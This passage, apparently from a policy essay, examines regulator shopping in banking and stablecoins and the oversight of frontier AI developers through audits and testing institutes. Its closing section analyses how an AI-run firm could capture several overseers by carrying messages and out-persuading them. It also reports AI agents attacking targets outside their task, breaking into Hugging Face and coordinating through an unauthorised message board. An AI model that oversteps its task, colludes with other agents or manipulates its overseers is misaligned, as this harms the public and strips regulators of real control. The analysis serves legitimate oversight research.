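The same incentive can make a regulator exaggerate. Standard Chartered maintained that 99.9% of the payments were lawful and that the rest came to less than $14 million. In the settlement it agreed that the conduct involved at least $250 billion, but this fell short of admitting that payments totaling that amount were illegal. British officials complained about the state's methods, and Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, suggested that regulators should finish an investigation before commenting on it publicly.

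The bank's problems continued after the settlement. In 2014 the department fined it another $300 million because its systems for spotting suspicious payments still did not work. In 2019 the bank paid about $1.1 billion to American and British authorities over further sanctions violations and weak controls. Much of that conduct dated from before the 2012 settlements. New York had pushed the federal agencies to act faster, but neither it nor they had found all the misconduct.

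### Los Angeles sues Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo set its branch staff demanding targets for accounts per customer. To meet them, employees opened accounts and credit cards customers had not asked for. The OCC was the bank's main supervisor and kept examiners there permanently. An internal review that the OCC published in 2017 found that its examiners had known since 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales targets. The examiners raised the matter with the executive in charge, but the review found no record that they had investigated the cause.

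The *Los Angeles Times* described the practices in December 2013. Mike Feuer, the elected City Attorney of Los Angeles, read the story, began an investigation and sued the bank in May 2015. He could not examine the bank, because federal law reserves that power for the OCC. But the Supreme Court had ruled in 2009 that state officials can go to court to enforce state law against a national bank, and California lets the attorneys of its largest cities sue businesses for unfair practices. Feuer could therefore gather evidence from customers and former employees without needing the OCC's files.

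The OCC, a federal regulator, had already criticised the bank's control of its sales practices in February 2015, and it did so more severely in June, a month after the lawsuit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created in 2010, had received tips from whistleblowers in 2013. Republican staff in the House of Representatives later accused the CFPB of acting slowly and relying on the city's work.

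On 8 September 2016 Wells Fargo settled cases over unauthorised accounts, paying $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $50 million to the city and county of Los Angeles, and $35 million to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. By then it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over roughly five years. The bank first estimated that staff might have opened about 2 million unauthorised accounts, then raised the estimate to 3.5 million in 2017. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its management, a restriction that lasted until June 2025.

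Feuer and Lawsky each had a legal power that the slower regulator could not take away, whereas the FDIC needed the OTS's cooperation and the New York Fed had no jurisdiction over AIG. But legal independence is not enough by itself. The Federal Reserve supervised Wells Fargo's parent company throughout, and the CFPB could examine the bank from 2011, yet neither took public action before Los Angeles did, and the city's own case started from a newspaper story.

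### How much these cases can prove

Official inquiries into a crisis start with failures. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) noted that it was legally instructed to examine major institutions that had failed, or would have failed without exceptional government help, and compared itself to the board that investigates aviation accidents. Such a board can often work out why an aircraft crashed, but it cannot tell from crashes alone whether one airline is more dangerous than another.

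Suppose 100 banks change supervisor, 1,000 do not, and 5% of each group later fail. An inquiry into the failures would find five banks that had switched, and probably some embarrassing emails from them, even though switching had not affected their risk of failure. Most of the banks that Rosen counted as switching never faced an inquiry. Citigroup needed one of the largest rescues of the crisis, and its main supervisors were the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the two agencies that Countrywide had left.

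Several members of the Commission made a related objection to its conclusions. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey*, Hennessey (2011) accepted that ineffective supervision partly explained Countrywide's lending and AIG's failure. But he and the colleagues who joined him thought it too simplistic to blame the crisis on either too little or too much regulation, since banks had also failed in European countries with quite different regulators.

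The public also hears selectively about successful interventions. Lawsky and Feuer became well known because they acted. Wells Fargo had branches in dozens of states, and the attorneys general of those states could have sued under their own consumer laws, yet none is known to have sued over the accounts before Los Angeles did. If 50 officials can each bring a case and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. On that view, the number of officials who could sue without permission protected customers. But the record is equally consistent with most additional overseers doing nothing and Los Angeles having been lucky in its City Attorney.

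Case studies show motives and methods better than statistical studies do. Agarwal and colleagues could measure how much softer state examiners were than federal ones, but they could not read what banks wrote about the examiners. Countrywide's briefing paper shows why at least one large lender preferred the OTS. A single case can also disprove a general claim. The FDIC's experience at WaMu is evidence against the claim that a second regulator with money at stake will reliably correct a lenient one.

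### New rules on changing charter

The campaign to restrict regulator shopping began before either inquiry reported. In January 2009 the *Washington Post* found that at least 30 banks facing federal action since 2000 had escaped it by moving to a state charter. The ABA Journal's article on the investigation put the total number of moves from federal to state charters in that period at about 240, so at least one in eight involved a bank facing federal action. The share may be higher, because less serious actions are confidential and some banks may have switched before an action they expected.

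The Columbia Journalism Review's *Solid Post Reporting on Regulation* (2009) highlighted Commerce Bank/Harrisburg, a Pennsylvania lender. In February 2008 federal regulators ordered it to limit its dealings with companies that its own officers and directors owned. The bank applied for a state charter, but this did not remove the conflict of interest that the order addressed.

In July 2009 the FFIEC, a council of federal and state banking agencies, responded by declaring that banks should change charter only for legitimate business and strategic reasons (FFIEC, 2009). Congress went further in section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The two sets of rules overlap, and the OCC told banks that the council's statement covers a broader range of circumstances and remains in effect alongside the statute.

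| | Council's statement, 2009 | Section 612, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Policy that the agencies apply to applications | Law |
| Banks affected | Those with serious enforcement actions pending or ratings worse than 2 | Those under a formal order, or a written agreement with their supervisor, over a significant problem |
| Effect | The new supervisor should not accept a bank to help it escape, and existing ratings and corrective plans carry over | The bank cannot convert unless the supervisor it is leaving does not object |

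Section 612 gives a troubled bank's current supervisor a limited veto over its move to another regulator. Suppose the OCC has a written agreement with a bank that lends too much to property developers, and the bank applies for a state charter. The state authority must send the OCC a plan for correcting the lending. If the OCC objects within 30 days, the conversion cannot go ahead. Congress thus required both authorities to consent to a troubled bank's conversion, where previously one authority's approval was enough.

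Congress also barred state banks from converting to a national charter while they are subject to a final enforcement action by a state attorney general, as the Federal Reserve noted in its 2012 guidance. Without this rule, a bank that lost a case in its home state could move to a federal regulator that had taken no part in the case.

None of these rules would clearly have stopped Countrywide from moving to the OTS. It was under no public enforcement order when it applied, and its dispute with the OCC was over appraisals and loans that it wanted to keep making. A rule strict enough to stop it would have to let a supervisor block a bank from leaving merely because the two disagreed, which would end the protection against unreasonable examiners that defenders of the dual system value.

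### The end of the OTS

The Dodd-Frank Act closed the route Countrywide had taken by abolishing the OTS. On 21 July 2011 the OCC took over supervision of federal thrifts, the FDIC of state-chartered thrifts, and the Federal Reserve of thrift holding companies. A national bank that becomes a federal thrift today therefore keeps the OCC as its supervisor. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations urged the OCC to finish dismantling the OTS, because some former OTS officials were trying to preserve their old agency's identity and influence within the OCC.

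Institutions could still choose between federal and state supervision after one regulator was abolished. By April 2012, 35 had applied to move from national to state charters since the changeover, according to *Small banks switching regulators to avoid new rules* (2012), a summary of a *New York Times* report. Community bankers complained that the OCC understood only "behemoth banks", while some experts described the moves as regulator shopping. Granja and Leuz found that the thrifts that remained generally faced stricter supervision.

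In November 2009 Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, proposed merging the OTS, the OCC and the supervisory work of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve into a single federal bank supervisor. This would have ended charter shopping among federal agencies, but also the FDIC's separate assessments of banks like WaMu. The Federal Reserve and many small banks opposed the plan, and Congress did not adopt it.

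### Proposals to redraw the agencies

The idea of merging the regulators returned in December 2024, when newspapers reported that advisers to the incoming Trump administration had asked whether the president could abolish the FDIC and move deposit insurance to the Treasury. Only Congress can make those changes. The OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were still issuing rules as separate agencies in the autumn of 2026 (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends*).

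A February 2025 executive order required independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review. It covered the Federal Reserve's supervision of banks but not its interest-rate decisions. Agencies that answer to the same office are more likely to relax or tighten oversight together, however many there are. In July 2025 Congress weakened the CFPB, one of the three authorities that settled with Wells Fargo in 2016, by cutting the cap on its funding by almost half, but did not abolish it.

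Another change would make state and national charters more alike. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*, reported on 17 September that the FDIC wanted to give some state banks the same exemption from other states' laws that national banks have. The proposal covers state banks serving customers in a state where they have no branch (Mondaq, *FDIC Board Proposes Two New Rules And Rescinds A 2016 Supervisory Statement*, 2026). Comments were due by 23 November.

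Under the proposal, an online bank with a Utah charter that lends to people in Colorado would be exempt from any Colorado rule that does not apply to national banks. The bank would then have less reason to seek a national charter, so this could reduce charter switching. But Colorado's officials would have fewer laws to enforce against the bank, which matters to anyone who thinks the lesson of the Wells Fargo affair is to keep many independent enforcers.

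### Stablecoin issuers and the $10 billion line

The GENIUS Act, which became US law on 18 July 2025, lets some stablecoin issuers choose their regulator. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. An issuer that is not a bank can apply to the OCC or, if it has no more than $10 billion of tokens in circulation, to a state regulator.

The law limits how far states can lower standards to attract issuers. A state's rules must be substantially similar to the federal ones, and a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must certify that they are. A state-regulated issuer that grows past $10 billion has 360 days to move to joint federal and state oversight. Otherwise, it must stop issuing new tokens until it falls back below $10 billion, unless it obtains a waiver.

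Shared rules did not stop state bank examiners from being more lenient than federal ones, however. State banks also always have a federal supervisor, whereas a stablecoin issuer below the threshold may have only its state regulator. Federal agencies can take enforcement action against such an issuer only in unusual and urgent circumstances, generally after giving the state 48 hours' notice. If states want issuers' fees and jobs, they could treat small issuers with leniency similar to that shown to small banks, without a stricter federal examiner alternating with the state's.

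The consequences should be limited at first, because most of the money is in a few very large tokens. Circle, the largest US-based issuer, is far above the threshold. But a firm with $9 billion of tokens has a reason to stop growing, or to split its business between two issuers if regulators let it. The law takes effect by 18 January 2027, and Hare and colleagues list the Federal Reserve's framework for the issuers it will oversee as still a proposal in late 2026.

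Some firms have chosen federal supervision. In December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved five national trust bank charters for digital-asset businesses, including BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos, which were converting from state trust charters. A firm with a national charter does not need separate licences in dozens of states, so these firms may not be seeking leniency. Their moves still resemble AIG's case, because a company that owns only an uninsured trust bank generally does not come under the Federal Reserve as a bank holding company. Hare and colleagues report that the Independent Community Bankers of America, which represents small banks, is challenging the OCC's rule on these charters.

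## Having several overseers for AI companies

Unlike small stablecoin issuers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cannot choose which governments have authority over them. But where a law or agreement calls for an outside auditor, the company usually selects and pays the auditor.

The European and American laws described below set duties for developers and let officials punish those that neglect them, but none requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. To escape punishment, a developer therefore has to win over every authority that could impose it.

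### Authorities a developer cannot choose

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, test its model, order the model off the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. National regulators can ask the Commission to act but cannot enforce these rules on their own, so a developer that won over the Commission would face no other European enforcer of them.

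In the United States, the states have moved first. California already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which acted alone against Standard Chartered in 2012. By July 2026 Illinois had enacted a third law, SB 315, which generally follows the other two, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and develop, deploy or operate them even partly in Illinois. Many of its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. A large developer with customers across the country will probably be subject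 to all three laws.

Because the three laws are similar, a developer mostly has one set of duties and several possible enforcers. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' results seem to support an arrangement close to this one, in which agencies share rules but act separately. But all three states will rely heavily on what the developer chooses to write down. If it leaves a danger out of its framework and reports, officials in California, New York and Illinois can all miss it.

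Reports from employees are one way around this. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting process, and staff can also call a hotline at the state attorney general's office, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Former employees also helped Los Angeles build its case against Wells Fargo.

### Auditors a developer chooses

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls are adequate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the auditor and developer may not have a financial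 interest in each other, and that the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

The ban on financial interests presumably doesn't extend to the auditor's fee, since the developer has to hire the auditor. Illinois has therefore kept the arrangement that Gujarat's experiment removed, in which the inspected party picks and pays its inspector. The developer also writes much of what the auditor checks, including the framework, which according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) must cover catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and the developer's internal use of its models. A cautious developer that promises a lot could fail an audit that a careless one with a vague framework passes.

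California's governor signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" that are competent to assess AI risks. The enacted text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly states that no developer has to engage one. These organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the fee may not depend on the result. This prevents a developer from paying a bonus for a clean report, but not from hiring a different organization the next year after an unfavorable one.

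Earlier drafts would have gone much further. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one draft had the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care. That would have made certification worth a lot of money and given developers good reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A later draft would have created a state commission to set safety standards, but the legislature dropped the commission on 24 August 2026. BSA, a software trade association, welcomed that change. Industry got much of what it asked for, but before calling this capture, Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that industry's efforts caused the change and that the public lost by it.

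From 2029, the companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws to register with the state first. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors from evaluating systems they built or negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards, but they may now apply as soon as the audit ends.

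AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company it audited, but neither California law requires the auditor to send its findings to the state. In Gujarat, the reports went to a regulator that already punished serious violations. The registry may matter more later, if lawmakers make audits mandatory. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, quotes an analyst who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", and reports that members of Congress introduced a bipartisan bill in July.

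On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. If the audits work like ordinary financial ones, each company will hire and pay its own auditor.

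### Testers who need the developer's cooperation

Governments also run their own testing institutes, chiefly Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Taxpayers fund them, so a developer can't reward a lenient tester with more business. But developers give them access to unreleased models largely by agreement, and neither can delay a release.

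The British institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra show both sides of this. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task. An outsider would have struggled to run that test without OpenAI's help, just as the FDIC needed the OTS's cooperation to examine Washington Mutual. The institute published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model.

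Private testers can depend on developers even more. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one it was investigating. Free credits are a reasonable way to get an expensive inquiry done quickly, and METR's report was unflattering to OpenAI. But a tester that expects to need such credits again has a reason to avoid harsh criticism.

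| Arrangement | Starts | Who selects the auditor or tester | Who pays | Can the developer choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | August 2026 | The Commission | The Commission | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No outside auditor | No outside auditor | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Yes, every year |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Criteria by 2028, registry by 2029 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Yes, including no auditor |
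| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Probably the developer | Probably the developer | Probably, and it can also withdraw |
| Government testing institutes | Already operating | The government | Taxpayers | It can usually refuse access |

A developer has to satisfy every authority that can punish it, but it needs only one auditor and can usually replace that auditor. Auditors are also the ones meant to look inside the company. If the authorities get most of their information from audit reports, a developer that finds one lenient auditor may satisfy every authority.

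### A market for private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019) proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require each AI company to choose one and buy its services. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and now works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in how governments regulate AI companies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.

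One proposed example is commercial drones, whose software an attacker might fool with misleading images. Suppose a government decides that drones may cause at most one serious accident in a million flights. It wouldn't say how to test a drone's vision system. Private regulators would work that out and sell their supervision to drone companies, and might have the power to fine them. The government would check the results, and could cancel the licence of a regulator whose clients' drones kept crashing.

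Clark and Hadfield argue that a government agency is unlikely to keep up with AI companies, but that private regulators could attract investors and engineers. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation's whole budget was about $6 billion, while Google's parent company alone spent $16.5 billion on research. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2026), a later and longer version, adds an argument about democracy. Governments short of expertise tend to let industry bodies write standards, and those bodies then settle questions of value, such as how much discrimination by a hiring program is tolerable. Under the proposal, elected governments would settle those questions and leave only the methods to the market. A private regulator could also hold licences in many countries, so governments that disagree about goals could still use the same testers.

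Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that the idea carries risks of capture and collusion, and they discuss two cases in which private oversight went badly. Credit rating agencies gave high grades to mortgage bonds that collapsed in 2008, and American aviation officials left much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own staff before two of the planes crashed. They are more hopeful about private certifiers of medical devices and the approved regulators of lawyers in the United Kingdom.

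They also warn that such a market can have too few regulators or too few clients. If 20 companies are split equally among four regulators, each regulator gets a fifth of its income from each client and can survive losing one. If there are only four companies, which looks closer to the situation in frontier AI, each regulator may depend on a single client for all its income. Having too few regulators also limits the government, because cancelling one of two licences leaves a monopoly.

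A regulatory market uses an any-may-approve rule, since a company needs only one licensed regulator and chooses which. The same rule led New York's garages to pass cars that should have failed. To prevent this, Clark and Hadfield propose that the government regulate the regulators, which works only if it can tell a strict regulator from a lenient one.

### Paying regulators for what they catch

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model of a market of AI regulators to study how a government should pay them. The model is based on evolutionary game theory, in which players copy others who are doing better and occasionally try something at random, instead of calculating the best strategy.

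The model has 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. A high-quality regulator catches unsafe work 60% of the time in the main example, and a low-quality one never does. Good testing leaves a regulator 1 unit worse off, so no regulator would invest in it without government money.

The companies see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave. They compete in pairs to be first with a new AI system. A company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast, but it has a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gains. A regulator that catches it slows it to half the speed of a safe company. On these figures, with a prize worth 100 units per period of safe development and safety work costing 1, the average payoffs come out like this:

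| Regulator and rival | Company works safely | Company skips safety |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality regulator, rival is safe | 49 | 60 |
| Low-quality regulator, rival skips safety | −1 | 30 |
| High-quality regulator, rival is safe | 49 | 44 |
| High-quality regulator, rival skips safety | 39 | 25 |

With a low-quality regulator, each company does better by skipping safety whatever its rival does, so both end up with a payoff of 30 when they could have had 49. With a high-quality regulator, each does better by being safe, whatever its rival does. Bova and colleagues use the term "dilemma zone" for the conditions in which companies are reckless but would be collectively better off if all were safe. When the speed advantage is 1.5, the zone covers disaster risks between about 33% and 78%. At higher risks, companies are careful even without a regulator.

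The government can pay regulators in either of two ways. A bounty pays them only when they catch a company being unsafe. What Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe work. With a payment of 1.2 units, regulators earn the following:

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
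|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because companies that can see how good their regulator is tend to end up there. A high-quality regulator deters these companies, so it never catches anyone or collects a bounty. Raising the bounty wouldn't help, since it would still go unpaid. Regulators learn to stop investing, companies stay reckless, and the market achieves nothing. Under the vigilant scheme, a regulator keeps its payment if it deters misconduct and loses it if misconduct gets through, so many regulators invest.

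This seems to conflict with Laffont and Meleu's scheme, which keeps regulators honest by paying them for proof. In that scheme, the water company's cost is already fixed when the regulators arrive, so there is something to find however good they are. But an AI company can change its behaviour if it expects a good regulator, which may leave nothing to find. Gujarat's bonus also avoided this problem, by rewarding auditors for matching the colleges' readings whether the plant was clean or dirty.

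The vigilant scheme is imperfect even in the model. If companies settle into always being safe, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one 0.2. Regulators then become low-quality, and unsafe companies can return. A larger payment leads to more high-quality regulators, but some of them restrain companies in conditions where, in the model, speed is worth the risk. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation.

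Bova and colleagues found that a government regulator with the same 60% detection rate would eliminate recklessness in the dilemma zone, which the market of private regulators does not. They still prefer the market, because private regulators stop investing where they can't deter anyone, and so interfere less where interference is harmful in the model. But the basic model measures the benefit to society only by the companies' combined payoffs. If skipping safety makes a company four times as fast, recklessness is better for society in the model unless the risk of disaster is above 75%, a threshold few people outside the companies would accept. When Bova and colleagues add large harms to outsiders, overregulation is no longer an important concern, which should also remove much of the market's advantage over a government regulator.

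The vigilant scheme also depends on someone discovering what the regulators missed. In the table, the government always does. If it finds only some of the lapses, a low-quality regulator keeps its 1.2 units whenever a lapse goes undiscovered, and investing is worthwhile only if the government finds more than five lapses in six. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must be able to monitor AI companies independently. That makes the proposal somewhat less appealing, since it is meant for governments that lack the expertise.

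### Side deals the model leaves out

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model capture, so no company in their model can pay its regulator to look away. They also acknowledge that the reward for being first to market could outweigh anything the government offers. Their figures suggest that capture could happen easily, if both sets of payoffs are in the same units. In the last row of the table, a high-quality regulator earns 0.2 and a low-quality one earns nothing, so a side payment of slightly more than 0.2 would be enough to make the high-quality regulator stop looking. A company whose rival is safe gains 11 by skipping safety. To outbid that company, the government would have to pay each regulator about 12 units, ten times the payment in the example, unless it could also threaten something worse than taking the money back, such as cancelling the licence.

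Bova and colleagues nevertheless argue that a market of many private regulators with overlapping responsibilities would be harder to capture than a single public regulator, because even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them. This holds if each company has to satisfy most of them. But in the model a company needs to work with only one, and under Clark and Hadfield's proposal the company chooses which. A company that wants leniency then has to find one agreeable regulator among 50, which becomes easier as more regulators are added.

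The model also leaves out companies' search for lenient regulators, because it assigns each company a regulator. Bova and colleagues expect that in a real market companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favourably. The model can include this effect only as part of the fixed advantage of 1 unit that low-quality regulators start with. In practice, that advantage would probably grow as more companies sought lenient regulators.

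In the journal version of the model, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference to the results, but cutting the number of AI companies to 10 weakened the benefit of paying auditors. The Illinois audit requirement will cover only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and there may well be fewer than 10 such developers for some years.

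A government could keep private testers but stop letting the companies they test choose them, as in the Gujarat experiment. It could assign each developer two licensed auditors at random, pay them from a developer-funded pool, and have them report to the state. A reckless developer would then seldom get two lenient auditors, as with garages picked at random. No audit arrangement in place or planned in 2026 works this way.

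## Whether one AI-run organization could capture several overseers

In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most of the operating decisions with little human direction. No such organization is publicly known to have captured even one regulator, and no researcher has directly tested whether one could. The argument that it could happen rests on models designed for human-run firms and on experiments that test narrower abilities.

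The businesses that AI systems run today are few and small. Fortune (2026) reported that the start-up Andon Labs put an AI-operated vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The start-up's co-founder said that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring. Bigger trials have gone less smoothly. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the AI manager of the company's café there ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that the café and a similar shop in San Francisco both rely on human employees and struggle to make a profit.

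An AI manager may also be easy to fool. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) mentions that people in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom quickly manipulated the AI agent that ran another vending machine. For now, regulators are more likely to face an ordinary company whose managers set the goals and leave most dealings with regulators to AI systems. Most of the argument applies to that company too, except that its managers can go to prison.

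### How a go-between could undo separation

The town that buys water saves an average of $14.40 by separating its accountant from its engineer, but only because each must decide whether to make a side deal without knowing what the other found.

The company deals with both regulators, so it is well placed to carry messages between them. If it could convince each one of what the other had found and would do, the two could act as one and the saving would disappear. Laffont allows for collusion between regulators by assuming some probability that they behave as a single regulator. If that probability is 50%, the expected saving falls to $7.20, and the most the town should spend on a second regulator falls from about $3.30 to $1.65.

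However, the company would find it hard to send a believable message. It wants both regulators to stay silent, so it would tell the accountant that the engineer had agreed to a deal whether or not he had. She would therefore learn nothing from the claim alone. She would need evidence that she could check, or long experience of the company telling her the truth.

Even if she believes the message, she may still report. Learning that the engineer will stay silent gives her a better reason to do so, because the town pays $80 to a regulator who reports alone, while her half of a shared bribe is worth at most $40. She would stay silent only to protect future bribes. With the town's figures, both regulators have proof in 18% of years, so sharing bribes earns each of them an average of $7.20 a year more than honesty would. Breaking the deal earns her an extra $40 once. Ignoring interest, she gains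 by keeping the deal only if she expects it to last at least another five and a half years.

The town can lengthen that period by raising the reward for a lone report. Each extra dollar of reward costs the town 24 cents on average, so it could raise the reward from $80 to $140 before spending the whole saving. At $140, the accountant would gain $100 by breaking the deal, so the deal would have to last nearly 14 years to be worth keeping.

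Frequent dealings shorten the time the deal would need to last. If the same two regulators judged the company on ten matters like this every year, that time would be only about seven months. A go-between is therefore a greater threat when one large organization deals repeatedly with the same few officials than when a small firm sees an inspector once a year.

### What an AI system would do differently from a lobbying office

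Companies could always pass messages between their regulators, so an AI system matters only if it does this better than a lobbying office. Suppose a company answers to six agencies and deals with four officials at each. It has 24 relationships to manage, and there are 276 pairs of officials who might compare what it has told them. In a human office, each lobbyist knows part of what the company has told officials and takes that knowledge along when changing jobs. An AI system with one shared memory could check every new statement against everything the company had said before, so it would be less likely to contradict itself by accident.

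AI could also make each relationship with an official much cheaper. If a lobbyist costs $150,000 a year and can keep up with 30 officials, each relationship costs $5,000 a year. If an AI system brought that down to $100, the same budget would cover 1,500 officials. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggested that companies with many regulators lobby less partly because they are unsure where to direct their money. A company that could afford to approach every regulator would not have to choose, so cheap contact could remove some of the protection that divided oversight may give.

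*Artificial Influence*, a conceptual paper from 2023, gives reasons why AI systems might also persuade better than people: they can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work, they do not tire, and they can adjust what they say in light of every earlier conversation. The paper also lists having no reputation to worry about as an advantage. For a go-between this is a handicap, because a regulator has little reason to trust promises from someone who loses nothing by breaking them. The company behind the system does have a reputation, but it is also a legal entity that a court can fine.

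### Evidence that AI systems can out-persuade professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In three of them, people recruited online rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI system or a human. They compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

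| Human persuaders | AI system's advantage |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online recruits | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 recruits | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| The debaters after eight hours of coaching | 4.1 points |
| The coached debaters, with the AI system held to human speed and message length | 0.0 points |

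In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

A modest advantage in persuading each person grows when a firm needs several people to agree. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. If these rates applied to three overseers who were all initially opposed, decided independently and all had to consent, the AI system would win over all three 11% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 3.9% for the human persuaders.

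Real overseers would probably be harder to persuade. The participants were talking to strangers about policies they had no duty to decide, and they had no colleagues to consult or files to check. The AI systems' advantage was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0), and examiners usually know a lot about the firms they supervise.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. A firm would have to repeat its efforts to keep an official on its side. AI makes repetition cheap, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

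The advantage seems to come from the amount of information that AI systems supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were almost no more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false. A bank examiner can look claims up, but each check takes time, and a firm that can produce 37 claims as easily as 12 can take up much of the examiner's time.

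Persuasion also gets around the rewards meant to keep regulators honest. Those rewards work on an accountant who knows she has found proof and is deciding whether to hide it. If the company has convinced her that the proof is a bookkeeping error, it doesn't need to bribe her, and she doesn't think she has anything to report.

### AI agents that act together

A single organization could use many AI agents at once, and there is some evidence that they can coordinate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that OpenAI's agents acted together over several days in July 2026 through an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used it, according to a short account by Greenblatt (2026) with the same title. However, the agents were coordinating with each other, and none had to win a human official's trust.

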